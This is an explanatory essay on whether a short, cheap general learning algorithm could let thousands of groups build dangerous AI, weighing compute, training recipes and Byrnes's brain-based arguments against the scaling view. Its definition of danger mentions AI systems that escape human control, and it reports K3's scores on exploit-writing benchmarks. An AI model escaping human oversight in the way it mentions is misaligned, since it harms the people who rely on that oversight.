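# Would a dangerous general learning algorithm be simple enough to spread once discovered?

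## Learning algorithms, and what it means for one to be simple

A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a trained model, a system that can do things its programmers never spelled out, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. Most AI systems in wide use today come from one family of these procedures, which starts with a large network of random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the network's answers. The method works best at a huge scale, so the most capable models (the "frontier") come from the handful of developers that can pay for the computers.

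Some researchers suspect that a much better learning algorithm exists, that a few pages would be enough to describe it, and that thousands of groups could use it to build dangerous AI once somebody finds it. Others think that few groups could build such a system, however short the algorithm, because they would also need computing power, data and accumulated engineering. The dispute is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use "simple" in several senses and don't always specify what would spread.

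### What can spread

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To train it, a computer takes a passage from the data, has the model predict each token from the ones before, and measures the error. It then uses calculus to find which way to move each number in the network to reduce the error, moves them all slightly, and repeats the process with another passage. That loop fits on a page of code. In *microgpt*, a post from February 2026, Andrej Karpathy put everything a small language model needs into 200 lines of plain Python, including the parts that programmers normally borrow from software libraries, and wrote that "everything else is just efficiency."

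According to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of the post, the resulting model has only 4,192 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and learns letter by letter from a list of 32,000 names. Its average error starts near 3.3, equivalent to guessing randomly among 27 symbols, and falls to about 2.37 after 1,000 training steps, roughly equivalent to guessing among eleven.

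The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 700 million times as many as Karpathy's. Its parameter file takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Both models are built on a recognisable relative of the one-page loop, but a group would have to invent, copy, buy or steal everything else that separates Kimi K3 from Karpathy's model.

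The idea behind a learning algorithm is the part short enough to fit on a page, and people can pass it on in a paper or a conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress that some of the techniques and design know-how they call algorithmic insights take only a brief conversation to convey.

The training recipe is the idea together with all the choices a team must make for it to work at scale, including the data, the settings and how to divide the work among thousands of chips. Some of these choices are mundane. The Korean model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is, like K3, a mixture of experts, a network split into many sub-networks of which only a few work on any given token. Its developers chose 256 experts because that number fitted their compute budget and, as a power of two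 and a multiple of 128, suited the way the chips share the calculation. They chose the number of attention heads (the components that relate tokens to one another) based on findings that Moonshot's team had published. A recipe contains hundreds of such decisions, and their effects add up. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that techniques particular to individual developers create differences of up to 61 times in the compute needed to reach the same capability.

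A trained model consists of numbers called weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes for K3. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without knowing how it was trained. OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, already listed seven providers serving K3 on 27 July 2026, the day Willison posted about the release.

Compute, the computation that goes into training or running a model, differs from the others because nobody can copy a chip over the internet. Training also takes far more compute than running. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that training a frontier model takes perhaps 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI work), while running the same model takes a cluster of only a few.

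A group that lacks one of these things can sometimes use another instead. It doesn't need a recipe if it has stolen weights, and it needs fewer chips if it has a good enough algorithm. The second possibility worries people most.

### Four senses of "simple"

A learning algorithm can be simple in the sense that it is *short to state*. How short depends on what the reader already knows. Karpathy's 200 lines of code would mean nothing to someone who doesn't know programming and calculus, but hundreds of thousands of people know both, so the relevant length is how much more they would need to be told.

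It can also *take little computation to run*, which for a learning algorithm has to mean little computation to train with, since a learner can't do anything without data or experience. Being short and taking little computation have very little to do with each other. A program that breeds digital creatures in a rich simulated world, copying the successful ones with small random changes, would be short, and in principle it might produce intelligence the way evolution did, but nobody could afford the computation. K3's weights, by contrast, have no short description, yet a few machines can run them.

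Simple can also mean *easy to reproduce from a description*. Chipmaking is easy to describe in outline. A factory coats a silicon wafer with a film that reacts to light, projects a pattern onto it, etches it, and repeats these steps many times. But very few companies can make the most advanced chips this way. Barnett calls chip manufacturing one of the most complex industrial processes ever developed and notes that new processes have historically taken decades to mature. Much of what a chip company has is tacit knowledge, skill that people gain by practice and can't fully convey in writing. If much of a training recipe is also tacit, an outsider who reads a short published idea might still face years of failed runs.

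Finally, an algorithm can be *easy to rediscover* by someone who has never seen it. A short algorithm can still be hard to find, just as a safe's combination is short and works for anyone who knows it but is hard to guess. A page of code holds around 2,000 characters, and if each carried even one bit of real choice, there would be 2^2000 possible pages, far too many to search blindly. When people do rediscover an idea, it's because earlier results have narrowed the search. Ease of rediscovery therefore depends on the state of the field and how many people are looking, and it can change in a few years even if the algorithm stays the same.

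### How much compute a better algorithm saves

The standard measure of how much compute a better algorithm saves is the compute-equivalent gain. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Suppose algorithm A reaches some level of performance with compute C, and a better algorithm B reaches the same level with C/f(C). The gain from A to B is then f(C). Earlier work had mostly used a single number for the gain, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes it as a function of C because the saving may depend on how much compute one starts with.

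Some algorithmic improvements save the same fraction of compute at every scale. The mixture-of-experts design, for example, cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 2, according to an estimate taken from the literature. A developer that would have used 10^20 FLOP on an ordinary network can get the same result with about 5 × 10^19, and one that would have used 10^24 can get it with about 5 × 10^23.

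The change from the LSTM to the transformer went differently. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory along; the transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced it and underlies today's language models. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both at many sizes and fitted a curve to each. Above a floor that no model can get below, the LSTM's error falls as 39.7 × C^−0.067 and the transformer's as 86.2 × C^−0.093. Setting the transformer's error at compute C/f equal to the LSTM's error at C, and solving for f, gives roughly

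f(C) ≈ C^0.28 / 4,200.

At 10^16 FLOP the gain is about 7. At 10^18 it is about 26, and at 10^20, well beyond the runs in the experiment, it would be somewhere near 94. Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by more than three and a half. (The gains they measured directly are close to this, 7.9 towards the lower end of their range and 29 towards the upper, and they extrapolate to about 77 at the compute levels of 2017.)

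Who can build what depends as much on the shape of f as on its size. A constant gain cuts training costs by the same factor for small and large laboratories. A scale-dependent gain, which grows with compute, gives the most to those who already have the most compute. Developers tend to quote a single multiplier, which doesn't show which kind of gain it is. Moonshot AI, for example, credits K3 with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor.

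There are two complications for algorithms that nobody has found yet. First, past gains may have favoured large computers partly because the developers looking for them had growing computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises this possibility, and adds that researchers stuck with a fixed amount of compute might instead find methods that make ever better use of small training runs. Second, if algorithm A levels off below some level of performance, no amount of compute will take it there, and f, the ratio between A and B, is undefined at that level. Somebody who believes that language models will stall short of human abilities, and that a different algorithm won't, is making a claim of this kind, which curves fitted to LSTMs and transformers can't settle.

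### What counts as dangerous

In this dispute, an AI system is dangerous if it could escape human control, give serious help to someone trying to cause mass harm, or help people build a system that does either. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" is a little wider because it also includes systems that someone could modify to meet one of these conditions. This matters most for downloadable weights, which anyone who has them can train further.

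The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), names misuse and loss of control among the main risks. It records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Helping to build a dangerous system also belongs on the list, because a model that is good at AI research and harmless in every other way could still find the better algorithm.

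None of these conditions has a precise threshold. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability, reports that K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working attacks on known flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. The best earlier model with downloadable weights scored 24 per cent, and the closed frontier models were well ahead of K3. K3 completed a longer attack scenario in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, which the testers ran with safeguards off, completed it in six or seven. K3 therefore has a real capacity for harm, and anyone with the disk space could download it. Barnett, writing at about the same time, still places existing systems below the line he calls catastrophic. Disagreements about how easily dangerous AI could spread are sometimes only disagreements about where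 to draw that line.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about a simple algorithm concerns a general learner, meaning a learning algorithm that can acquire skills in most domains without anyone redesigning it for each one. The worry depends on four premises.

1. **Short.** A general learner capable of producing dangerous AI is short to state.
2. **Cheap.** It runs, training included, on hardware that thousands of groups own or can rent.
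3. **Reproducible.** Competent people outside the group that found it can get it working, from a description or by finding it again themselves.
4. **Unstoppable.** Neither secrecy nor law can prevent this for long.

If all four hold, a great many actors will be able to build dangerous AI soon after the discovery. People in this debate call this proliferation.

The first premise matters less than its prominence suggests. Language models already come close to satisfying it, since much of the method fits in Karpathy's file, yet frontier models have stayed with a few developers because training one takes tens of thousands of GPUs. A new algorithm would have to differ from today's language models on the second premise, which can hold to different degrees. Barnett thinks that in the extreme case, where one consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through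 compute would probably become infeasible. If training took a hundred GPUs, many companies and universities could still do it, but inspectors would have something to look for.

The premises are also not independent, so it would be a mistake to give each a probability and multiply them. An idea that can be explained in a conversation is harder to keep secret than one that fills a thousand files, so evidence for the first premise is also some evidence for the fourth. The second premise becomes more plausible as computers get cheaper, even if nobody discovers anything. Even if the whole argument fails, dangerous AI could still spread through copies of the weights of a model that only a rich developer could have trained.

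Three views dominate the debate over these premises. The first is that the human brain is evidence that a compact learner far more efficient than today's language models remains to be found, and that whoever finds it will need very little hardware. The second is that compute is the real barrier, however short the algorithm may be. Gwern's *llm catapult* sums up this scaling view as the claim that intelligence is enough compute applied to a search over programs. The third is that the barrier is accumulated know-how. It draws support from work such as *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, in which the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby (2023) describes the human mind as packed with evolved tricks, hacks and heuristics, which would mean there is no short algorithm to find.

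## The view that a compact and cheap learner remains to be found

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on the safety of brain-like AI, has made the fullest recent case for this view. In June 2025 he argued that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that human brains have and language models lack. He thinks developers of language models compensate with enormous computers and enormous amounts of engineering. He doesn't expect this approach ever to produce superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain.

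He guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system with human-level abilities from scratch, using about a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. Once the new kind of AI did anything impressive, he expects that reaching superintelligence would take another 0 to 30 person-years of research, and at most about two calendar years. (*AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models progress very fast, puts a similar gap at millions of person-years.) He thinks tens of thousands of actors could then train their own, so he has little hope for regulation. He says the discovery is probably 5 to 25 years away, but that nobody really knows.

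Byrnes doesn't say how many pages the algorithm would fill, but John Carmack, who programmed the video games *Doom* and *Quake* and later founded an AI company, has estimated the length of the code. He told the magazine *Dallas Innovates* in 2023 that a general AI would take tens of thousands of lines, not millions, so one person could conceivably write it. He thought that probably fewer than six key insights were missing, each short enough to fit on the back of an envelope. Such a program would be about a hundred times longer than Karpathy's file but still short for commercial software. Carmack's estimate doesn't cover how many chips the program would need.

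The missing piece could also be a new way of training existing kinds of neural networks. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern proposes training extremely oversized networks, with very large adjustments at each step, on small, diverse and heavily filtered datasets. He expects such networks to learn from far fewer examples and with less compute. Anyone could pass this idea on in a sentence, but a network that large probably wouldn't fit on a gaming graphics card.

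### One learning system or many

Byrnes's main evidence that a better algorithm exists is the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the whole sheet runs more or less one learning algorithm, starts out untrained, and accounts for most of what is special about human intelligence. People invented farming, computers and rockets, all with this same brain design.

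Some experiments support the claim of uniformity. Michael Nielsen describes one in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. In work published in 2000, Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally processes sound. That region developed a disorderly version of the map of direction-sensitive cells found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to respond differently to lights flashing from different directions. Some blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process partly in what would otherwise be visual cortex.

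However, brain regions with the same function are in the same place in nearly everyone. Damage to one region can remove a single ability, such as recognising faces, and sometimes no other region takes it over. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky concluded from evidence like this that the mind is a large collection of different mechanisms ("The trick is that there is no trick"), which is close to Tooby's view. But a uniform cortex could produce the same layout if each region specialised in the data it received, since the nerves from the eyes reach the same place in everyone. Nielsen adds that different regions might arise from common principles, just as gravity explains the motions of both comets and planets. He also warns against reading too much into the ferret experiments, which tested only very crude vision.

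The ferret experiments make it likely that the cortex is more uniform than a map of its functions suggests. But Byrnes himself says the cortex relies on deeper structures such as the thalamus and the basal ganglia, and a newborn also has drives, such as hunger and curiosity, that affect what it pays attention to and learns. These structures and drives may be less uniform than the cortex.

It would be more awkward for Byrnes if the cortex runs one general algorithm and we already have it, or something close. Some researchers think the cortex builds a large predictive model of the world, much as a language model does, and that language models mainly lack the surrounding machinery. Several rivals to the transformer now perform about as well and none performs much better, so they may all be near the same limit. Byrnes's side can answer that the limit applies only to this family of methods. He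 also points out that neuroscientists have dozens of incompatible theories of what the cortex's six layers do, and that a correct and complete theory would run as a program able to do whatever the cortex can do. No existing theory comes close. This is a fair reason to think that nobody understands the cortex, but its algorithm could still turn out to be long or need a lot of compute.

### What fits in a genome

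The size of the human genome limits how long the brain's learning algorithm can be. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to record. That comes to 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes, for the whole body. Kimi K3's weights take up about 2,000 times as much space. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genome to list, so the genome can only contain something like a plan for building the brain and a way of learning.

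Nielsen gets a smaller number by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Their DNA differs at roughly 125 million base pairs, which is 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of the difference concerns the brain, so he assumes half and arrives at 125 million bits. At about one bit per letter of English, that is 25 million words, or some 30 times the length of the King James Bible. Even a coarse description of every connection in the brain would be about half a billion times longer.

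Both figures are far more than a few pages, but they are only upper limits, since much of the DNA may do nothing or adjust minor details, and an engineer might find a shorter route to the same result. Nielsen's smaller figure also assumes that the interesting principles of human thought lie in the DNA that chimpanzees lack. If human brains are only a modest upgrade, most of the algorithm is in the DNA that the two species share, and the difference between them can't be used to estimate its length. Nielsen would like a simple algorithm to exist and thinks researchers should act as though it does, but he doubts that anyone will ever find one under a thousand lines long.

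One objection to this calculation is that 775 megabytes could understate what an engineer would have to write, because DNA needs a cell to read it, and the cell's chemistry does much that the DNA doesn't specify. In the same way, a one-line program can be short only because it calls on a huge library. The objection is weaker than it first seems, because most of the cell's machinery is itself a product of the genome, and a liver cell uses much the same machinery without being able to think. It would be serious if some of what makes brains learn well came from the physics of growing tissue, which engineers would need a lot of code to imitate, but so far there is little reason to believe that.

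A different worry comes from the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who argued in 2019 that animals owe much of their ability to evolution and comparatively little to clever learning during their lives. A newborn foal can stand within hours, before it has had time to learn how. On this view, evolution is a vast earlier round of training whose results must fit in the genome to reach the next generation, a limit Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The bottleneck supports Byrnes's view in one way, because evolution can't have passed down more than 775 megabytes of results, however long it trained. But a short result can take a very long search to find. If human learning depends on a few thousand well-chosen settings, such as how strongly an infant prefers faces or novelty, someone who had the list could copy it in a second, but someone who had only the general idea might need to run an evolutionary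 search of their own.

Some of these settings are probably easy to rediscover. Programmers got game-playing systems through *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player who explores at random almost never scores, by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Drives more finely tuned to human life could be much harder to rediscover.

### How much did evolution have to add?

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) is mainly about how fast an AI could improve itself, but its discussion of the speed of evolution bears directly on how simple a general learning algorithm could be.

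Natural selection builds complicated machinery slowly because the parts have to evolve in order. If gene B helps only animals that already have gene A, then A must become common before selection can favour B. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through the whole population, and in a population of N this takes around 2 ln(N)/s generations. With a 3 per cent advantage in a population of 500,000, that is about 875 generations. Many mutations can spread at once, but only if they don't depend on one another.

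Humans and chimpanzees are only a few hundred thousand generations apart. Yudkowsky thinks this is too few for a mostly new organ to evolve, and that the anatomy supports this, since human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex and various small changes. Yet only humans have been to the Moon. If such small changes to the brain made that possible, general intelligence can't require a long list of separate inventions on top of an ape's brain. He adds that engineers can do things evolution can't, because they can aim at a whole design. For example, evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a partly formed wheel is of no use to an animal.

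The argument is good evidence that the last step was small, but it is weaker on the earlier steps. Evolution had already been improving animal brains for hundreds of millions of years, and engineers, who have no ape brain to start from, can't skip those steps. Yudkowsky acknowledges this head start. He also allows that selection on brains may have become much more intense in our ancestors, in which case the large gain took a large amount of selection. And a good part of the gap between the species must come from culture, since a human raised alone would not get to the Moon either.

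In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), Jacob Cannell draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. He agrees that the brain is a general learner and has long argued for that view. But he concludes that a radically better design is unlikely to exist, because evolution searched the possible designs for hundreds of millions of years and kept arriving at similar solutions in distant lineages, and human researchers have since found much the same solution in large neural networks. This would count against the claim that AI could be vastly more efficient than a brain. Byrnes's argument requires only that the brain be much more efficient than today's language models, and the dispute over that claim is quantitative.

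### From a lifetime to a number of operations

Comparing a brain with a training run requires an estimate, in FLOP, of the computation a brain does while a person grows up. Ajeya Cotra made one in a 2020 draft report on AI timelines, and Byrnes discusses her method in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). She used the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's median estimate that 10^15 FLOP per second would be enough to match what a brain does. Over thirty years, or about 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the roughly 2 × 10^25 used to train GPT-4.

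Cotra then multiplied the result by about 1,000, partly because human artefacts tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and gave the approach a weight of only 5 per cent. Byrnes thinks the figure should be adjusted downward instead, because Carlsmith had already translated the brain's activity into computer operations and a further adjustment for artificial systems counts the same thing twice. He also argues that nobody who understood the brain's algorithm would simulate its cells one by one. A laptop multiplies two numbers in nanoseconds, but it would take far longer if it had to simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same calculation. Similarly, one line of code using a sine function can replace a ring of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm.

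Cannell, who thinks the brain is nearly as efficient as possible, estimates that training a human-level system would take 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP on current chips. The table shows how long training would take under each estimate with ten high-end GPUs and with 10,000, assuming each GPU performs 10^15 operations per second without pause, which is faster than in real training runs.

| Estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | On 10 GPUs | On 10,000 GPUs |
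|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes in 2025, a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10^22 | 23 days | 33 minutes |
| Cotra's lifetime figure, unadjusted; Cannell's low end | 10^24 | 3 years | 28 hours |
| Cannell's high end | 10^26 | 320 years | 4 months |
| Cotra's figure times 1,000 | 10^27 | 3,200 years | 3 years |

The top row agrees with Byrnes's statement elsewhere that a single card might take many months and ten data-centre chips a couple of weeks. Its figure is fifty times lower than the unadjusted lifetime figure, and the only support for that factor is his judgement about how little computation a computer would need to do what neurons do. He says openly that this judgement rests on opinions about which computations the brain performs. The pocket calculator analogy shows that the reduction could be large, but not how large, because nobody knows the brain's algorithm and some parts of it may have no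 shortcut like the sine function.

If Byrnes's estimate is too low by a factor of fifty, training would take 10^24 FLOP. That much compute cost less than a million dollars to rent in 2025, so thousands of companies and universities could have paid for it. The estimate would have to be too low by a factor of several thousand before only large developers could afford the training. In 2021 Byrnes made the milder claim that training would plausibly cost under $10 million. By "plausibly" he meant a probability of perhaps 25 per cent or more, and the claim rested on assumptions he didn't fully endorse.

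Memory is a separate problem. A model with one single-byte parameter for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would take up 100 terabytes. Cannell's lower estimate of the brain's capacity, about 10 terabytes, is a hundred times what a high-end data-centre GPU can hold, and gaming cards hold less. Byrnes would again reply that an efficient program needn't copy the brain connection by connection. He may be right, but his hypothetical program would have to be much smaller than the brain as well as much faster.

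### Thirty hours behind the wheel

People often argue that a better algorithm exists by pointing out how little data humans need. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while Waymo's cars have covered some 200 million miles. A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while frontier language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Byrnes has used the driving example, and in 2026 it led to a long exchange with critics who think such comparisons are unfair.

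They have a strong point. The teenager has already spent 16 or 17 years learning how objects move, what other people are likely to do and how to control a body. The 30 hours only adapt a trained system to a new task. A 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues suggests how much this earlier learning helps. They took a simple video game and disguised everything that players would normally recognise, such as ladders, keys and spikes. People needed less than two minutes to finish the original but more than twenty to finish the disguised version, which many of them explored almost at random.

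Machines with the right kind of training can also learn from little data. EfficientZero V2, a system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan, beats the human average on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play, although it still does badly on some games that need long exploration. It trains on experience simulated by its model and reuses old experience, so it does far more computation for each real example. Larger networks also need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain, counting each connection as a parameter, is larger than any network that developers are known to have trained. If these are the reasons humans learn from so little data, a machine that does the same will need a lot of compute and memory. One critic concluded that even the least compute-intensive route to general AI probably needs at least a thousand times more compute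 than the best consumer graphics card can supply.

Byrnes replied that he had meant something else. He says that no general learning algorithm that exists today would end up driving like a person after 30 hours in a real car, even if it first had the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with unlimited videos and books. If one could, he argues, somebody would have used it in place of the enormous effort that Waymo and Tesla have put in. The critics answer that the resulting model might be far too big for a car, since Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory. One of them gave about a 60 per cent chance that a greatly enlarged relative of EfficientZero, with two years of varied driving experience and a few ordinary additions, could drive as well as a person.

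Byrnes also doubts that people are intelligent because of the amount of data their senses take in. He estimates that more than 99 per cent of it is visual, yet people blind from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else. This is a good objection to closing the gap by counting every image that reaches a child's eye as training data, but it doesn't address the explanation based on the brain's size. Byrnes accepts that the brain could in principle be something like a language model with 100 trillion parameters. He rejects the idea on other grounds, including that people keep learning all their lives and that the circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer.

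The driving example is therefore weaker evidence about compute than it seems. Byrnes says that data efficiency isn't his main reason for expecting low compute, and that he relies more on his estimate of how much computation the brain does. The top row of the table therefore stays about the same.

### Would a weaker version come first?

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, has argued for years against a sudden jump. He argues that before anyone builds a system that is extremely good at something valuable, somebody will usually have built a mediocre one, which will attract money and competitors. The world will therefore have been adjusting for a while by the time the very good version arrives. If a compact learner follows this pattern, its early versions will be slow and unreliable but useful enough for people to notice.

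Byrnes has two replies. First, he argues that a new kind of AI won't attract much attention or earn much until it can do something language models can't, and they can already do a great deal. It could remain a niche subject for years while its developers make most of the progress. Second, he thinks that by the time it can do something new, little work will be left. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself, took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human but hardly any more to go far beyond it. He thinks that imitating human text gets language models to human level quickly but also makes it hard for them to go further, and that a system that had to work everything out for itself wouldn't have this limit.

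AlphaZero is a favorable example because the rules of Go provide a perfect simulator and a clear winner. A system that had to learn medicine or politics would get slower and less clear feedback, so it might stay mediocre for longer. Byrnes says he can't think of anything that would hold it back at that stage. But people often fail to foresee what will slow down an engineering project, so his not being able to think of an obstacle is weak support for a figure as low as 30 person-years.

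The objection matters to the spread of dangerous AI mainly because of timing. Weaker versions of the method would give governments and developers some warning, but they would also give more people a chance to learn it before it became dangerous. They wouldn't make the final version any more expensive to train.

### Why has nobody found it?

The simplest objection is that companies have spent billions of dollars looking for better algorithms, so somebody would have found this one by now. Cotra made a version of it, arguing that if 10^24 FLOP were enough to train such a system, several companies could have done it years ago, and none did. Byrnes answers that companies could not have done this without knowing the algorithm. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they first became possible, but gives a few examples that did, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin.

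His best-known example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Anyone who proved it would win a million dollars and lasting fame, but as of June 2025 nobody had. He said this didn't mean a proof would have to be intricate, because many proofs look elegant once found.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and several independently written programs had checked the result.

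This supports part of Byrnes's argument. Generations of excellent mathematicians had strong reasons to look for a proof that existed, and they all missed it. So a failure to find something is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

The proof gives much less support to the idea that the missing thing will turn out to be simple. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio has said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes Alpöge's description of the written version as an "unreadable travesty of slop". Lean code is always much longer than the argument a mathematician would write, and first proofs often shrink, so someone may yet find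 a short one. But for now, the example Byrnes chose looks more like a large body of accumulated knowledge than a few short insights. It also suggests that mathematicians in 1950 couldn't have found this particular proof, because much of what it uses didn't exist yet.

The comparison with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weak, because an incomplete proof wins no prize, while a learning algorithm nine-tenths as good as the best can be worth billions. Companies therefore have a reason to improve their algorithms step by step, which makes them less likely to miss the best one altogether. A closer parallel is the fast algorithm that AI systems found in October 2026 for 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, because it is at least an algorithm, and one that many researchers had assumed couldn't exist.

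### What language models have done since

Claude's part in the proof challenges Byrnes's view more than the proof's length does. In 2025 he expected language models to remain useful research tools, like programming software and search engines, and he thought that existing human knowledge naturally limited what they could do. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Search engines do not make suggestions of that kind, and the result was not part of existing human knowledge.

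Alpöge spent months guiding the work. In an earlier attempt, staff at Anthropic asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and it produced a new partial result instead. But expert guidance isn't always necessary. Torres notes that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most of which came from a single prompt.

Byrnes's own test was whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. He said that current AI was nowhere near able to do this, and that language models never would be. A mathematical proof doesn't meet that test. A model can use Lean to check at once whether a step is valid, while the founder of a company may wait years to find out whether a decision was right. It is still possible to hold that language models lack an important ingredient, but it is harder now to say that the ingredient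 is the ability to go beyond what people already know.

He doesn't appear to have changed his mind. In the 2026 exchange he repeated that artificial general intelligence, as he defines it, doesn't exist yet, and that the brain learns from far less data than any current method. In July 2026 he added a note to his original essay about the steady stream of algorithmic improvements in language models, which others take as a sign that progress comes from many small steps. He thinks this account is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it's true, he attributes it to language models' dependence on data and compute, and he doesn't expect it to apply to brain-like AI.

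If Byrnes is right that a better algorithm exists, language models might find it. He thought this unlikely in 2025 and wasn't sure it would matter, since the world would be just as dangerous afterwards. But it could matter a good deal for who gets the algorithm first. Byrnes pictures a small group working on an unfashionable idea and publishing as it goes. If the search mostly takes large numbers of the best models, one of the few companies that have them is most likely to find the algorithm, and it could keep the algorithm to itself.

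## The views that compute or accumulated know-how is the barrier

Supporters of the two rival views think thousands of people could learn the key ideas of AI and still be unable to build a dangerous system, because they would lack the computers (on one view) or the accumulated know-how (on the other).

### Why methods that use more compute tend to win

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a founder of reinforcement learning, reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods able to use more computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers usually plan as if their computers will stay the same, which would make adding expert knowledge one of the few ways to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends.

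A chess program, for example, looks ahead through possible moves and scores the positions it reaches. A typical position offers about 35 moves, but a standard shortcut lets the program skip most of them, so looking one move further multiplies the work by about six. If a programmer adds an expert's rules about exposed kings and weak pawns, and scoring each position then takes 36 times as long, the program judges positions better but looks two moves less far ahead. That may be worthwhile on a slow computer. A computer a thousand times faster lets the program look almost four moves further, where it can often detect danger to a king by finding the checkmate itself. The rules are then less useful, but they still shorten the search by two moves.

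In 1997 a chess program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls that many computer-chess researchers were dismayed and said that people didn't play by brute force. He finds the same pattern in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs containing knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In each case, expert knowledge helped at first, but then progress levelled off. An expert's rules don't get better on a faster computer, whereas a learning method can use the extra speed to train a larger network or go through more examples.

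Sutton also thinks that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that programmers should therefore build in only the methods for finding and storing that complexity. A short learning algorithm can then produce an enormous trained model, as with Kimi K3 and the one-page training loop. This supports the scaling view, but only while the necessary computers remain expensive.

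The roboticist Brooks (2019) replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. Sutton's own account of computer vision shows one difficulty with his argument. He says that modern networks build in little more than convolution and a few related assumptions. Convolution applies the same small detector to every part of an image, because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Somebody had to notice that and design a network around it, so the winning methods do contain human knowledge, though in this case it can be stated in one sentence.

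A bigger limitation is that Sutton compares general methods with hand-built ones, while the learner Byrnes proposes would be copied from the cortex and so would be another general method. Sutton's history doesn't rule out a general method that needs a thousandth of the compute. It does suggest that such a learner would work even better on a big computer, so the richest developers would probably have the best version, but the version on a small computer might already be dangerous.

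### Know-how that may already be widespread

Sutton's argument depends on computing getting cheaper, so it implies that any given compute barrier will eventually fall. In 2025, the computer scientist Oliver Sourbut argued that soon after the first people can build powerful AI, practically anyone might be able to, because compute gets cheaper and AI techniques are usually simple once discovered. He added that much of the necessary know-how may already be widespread.

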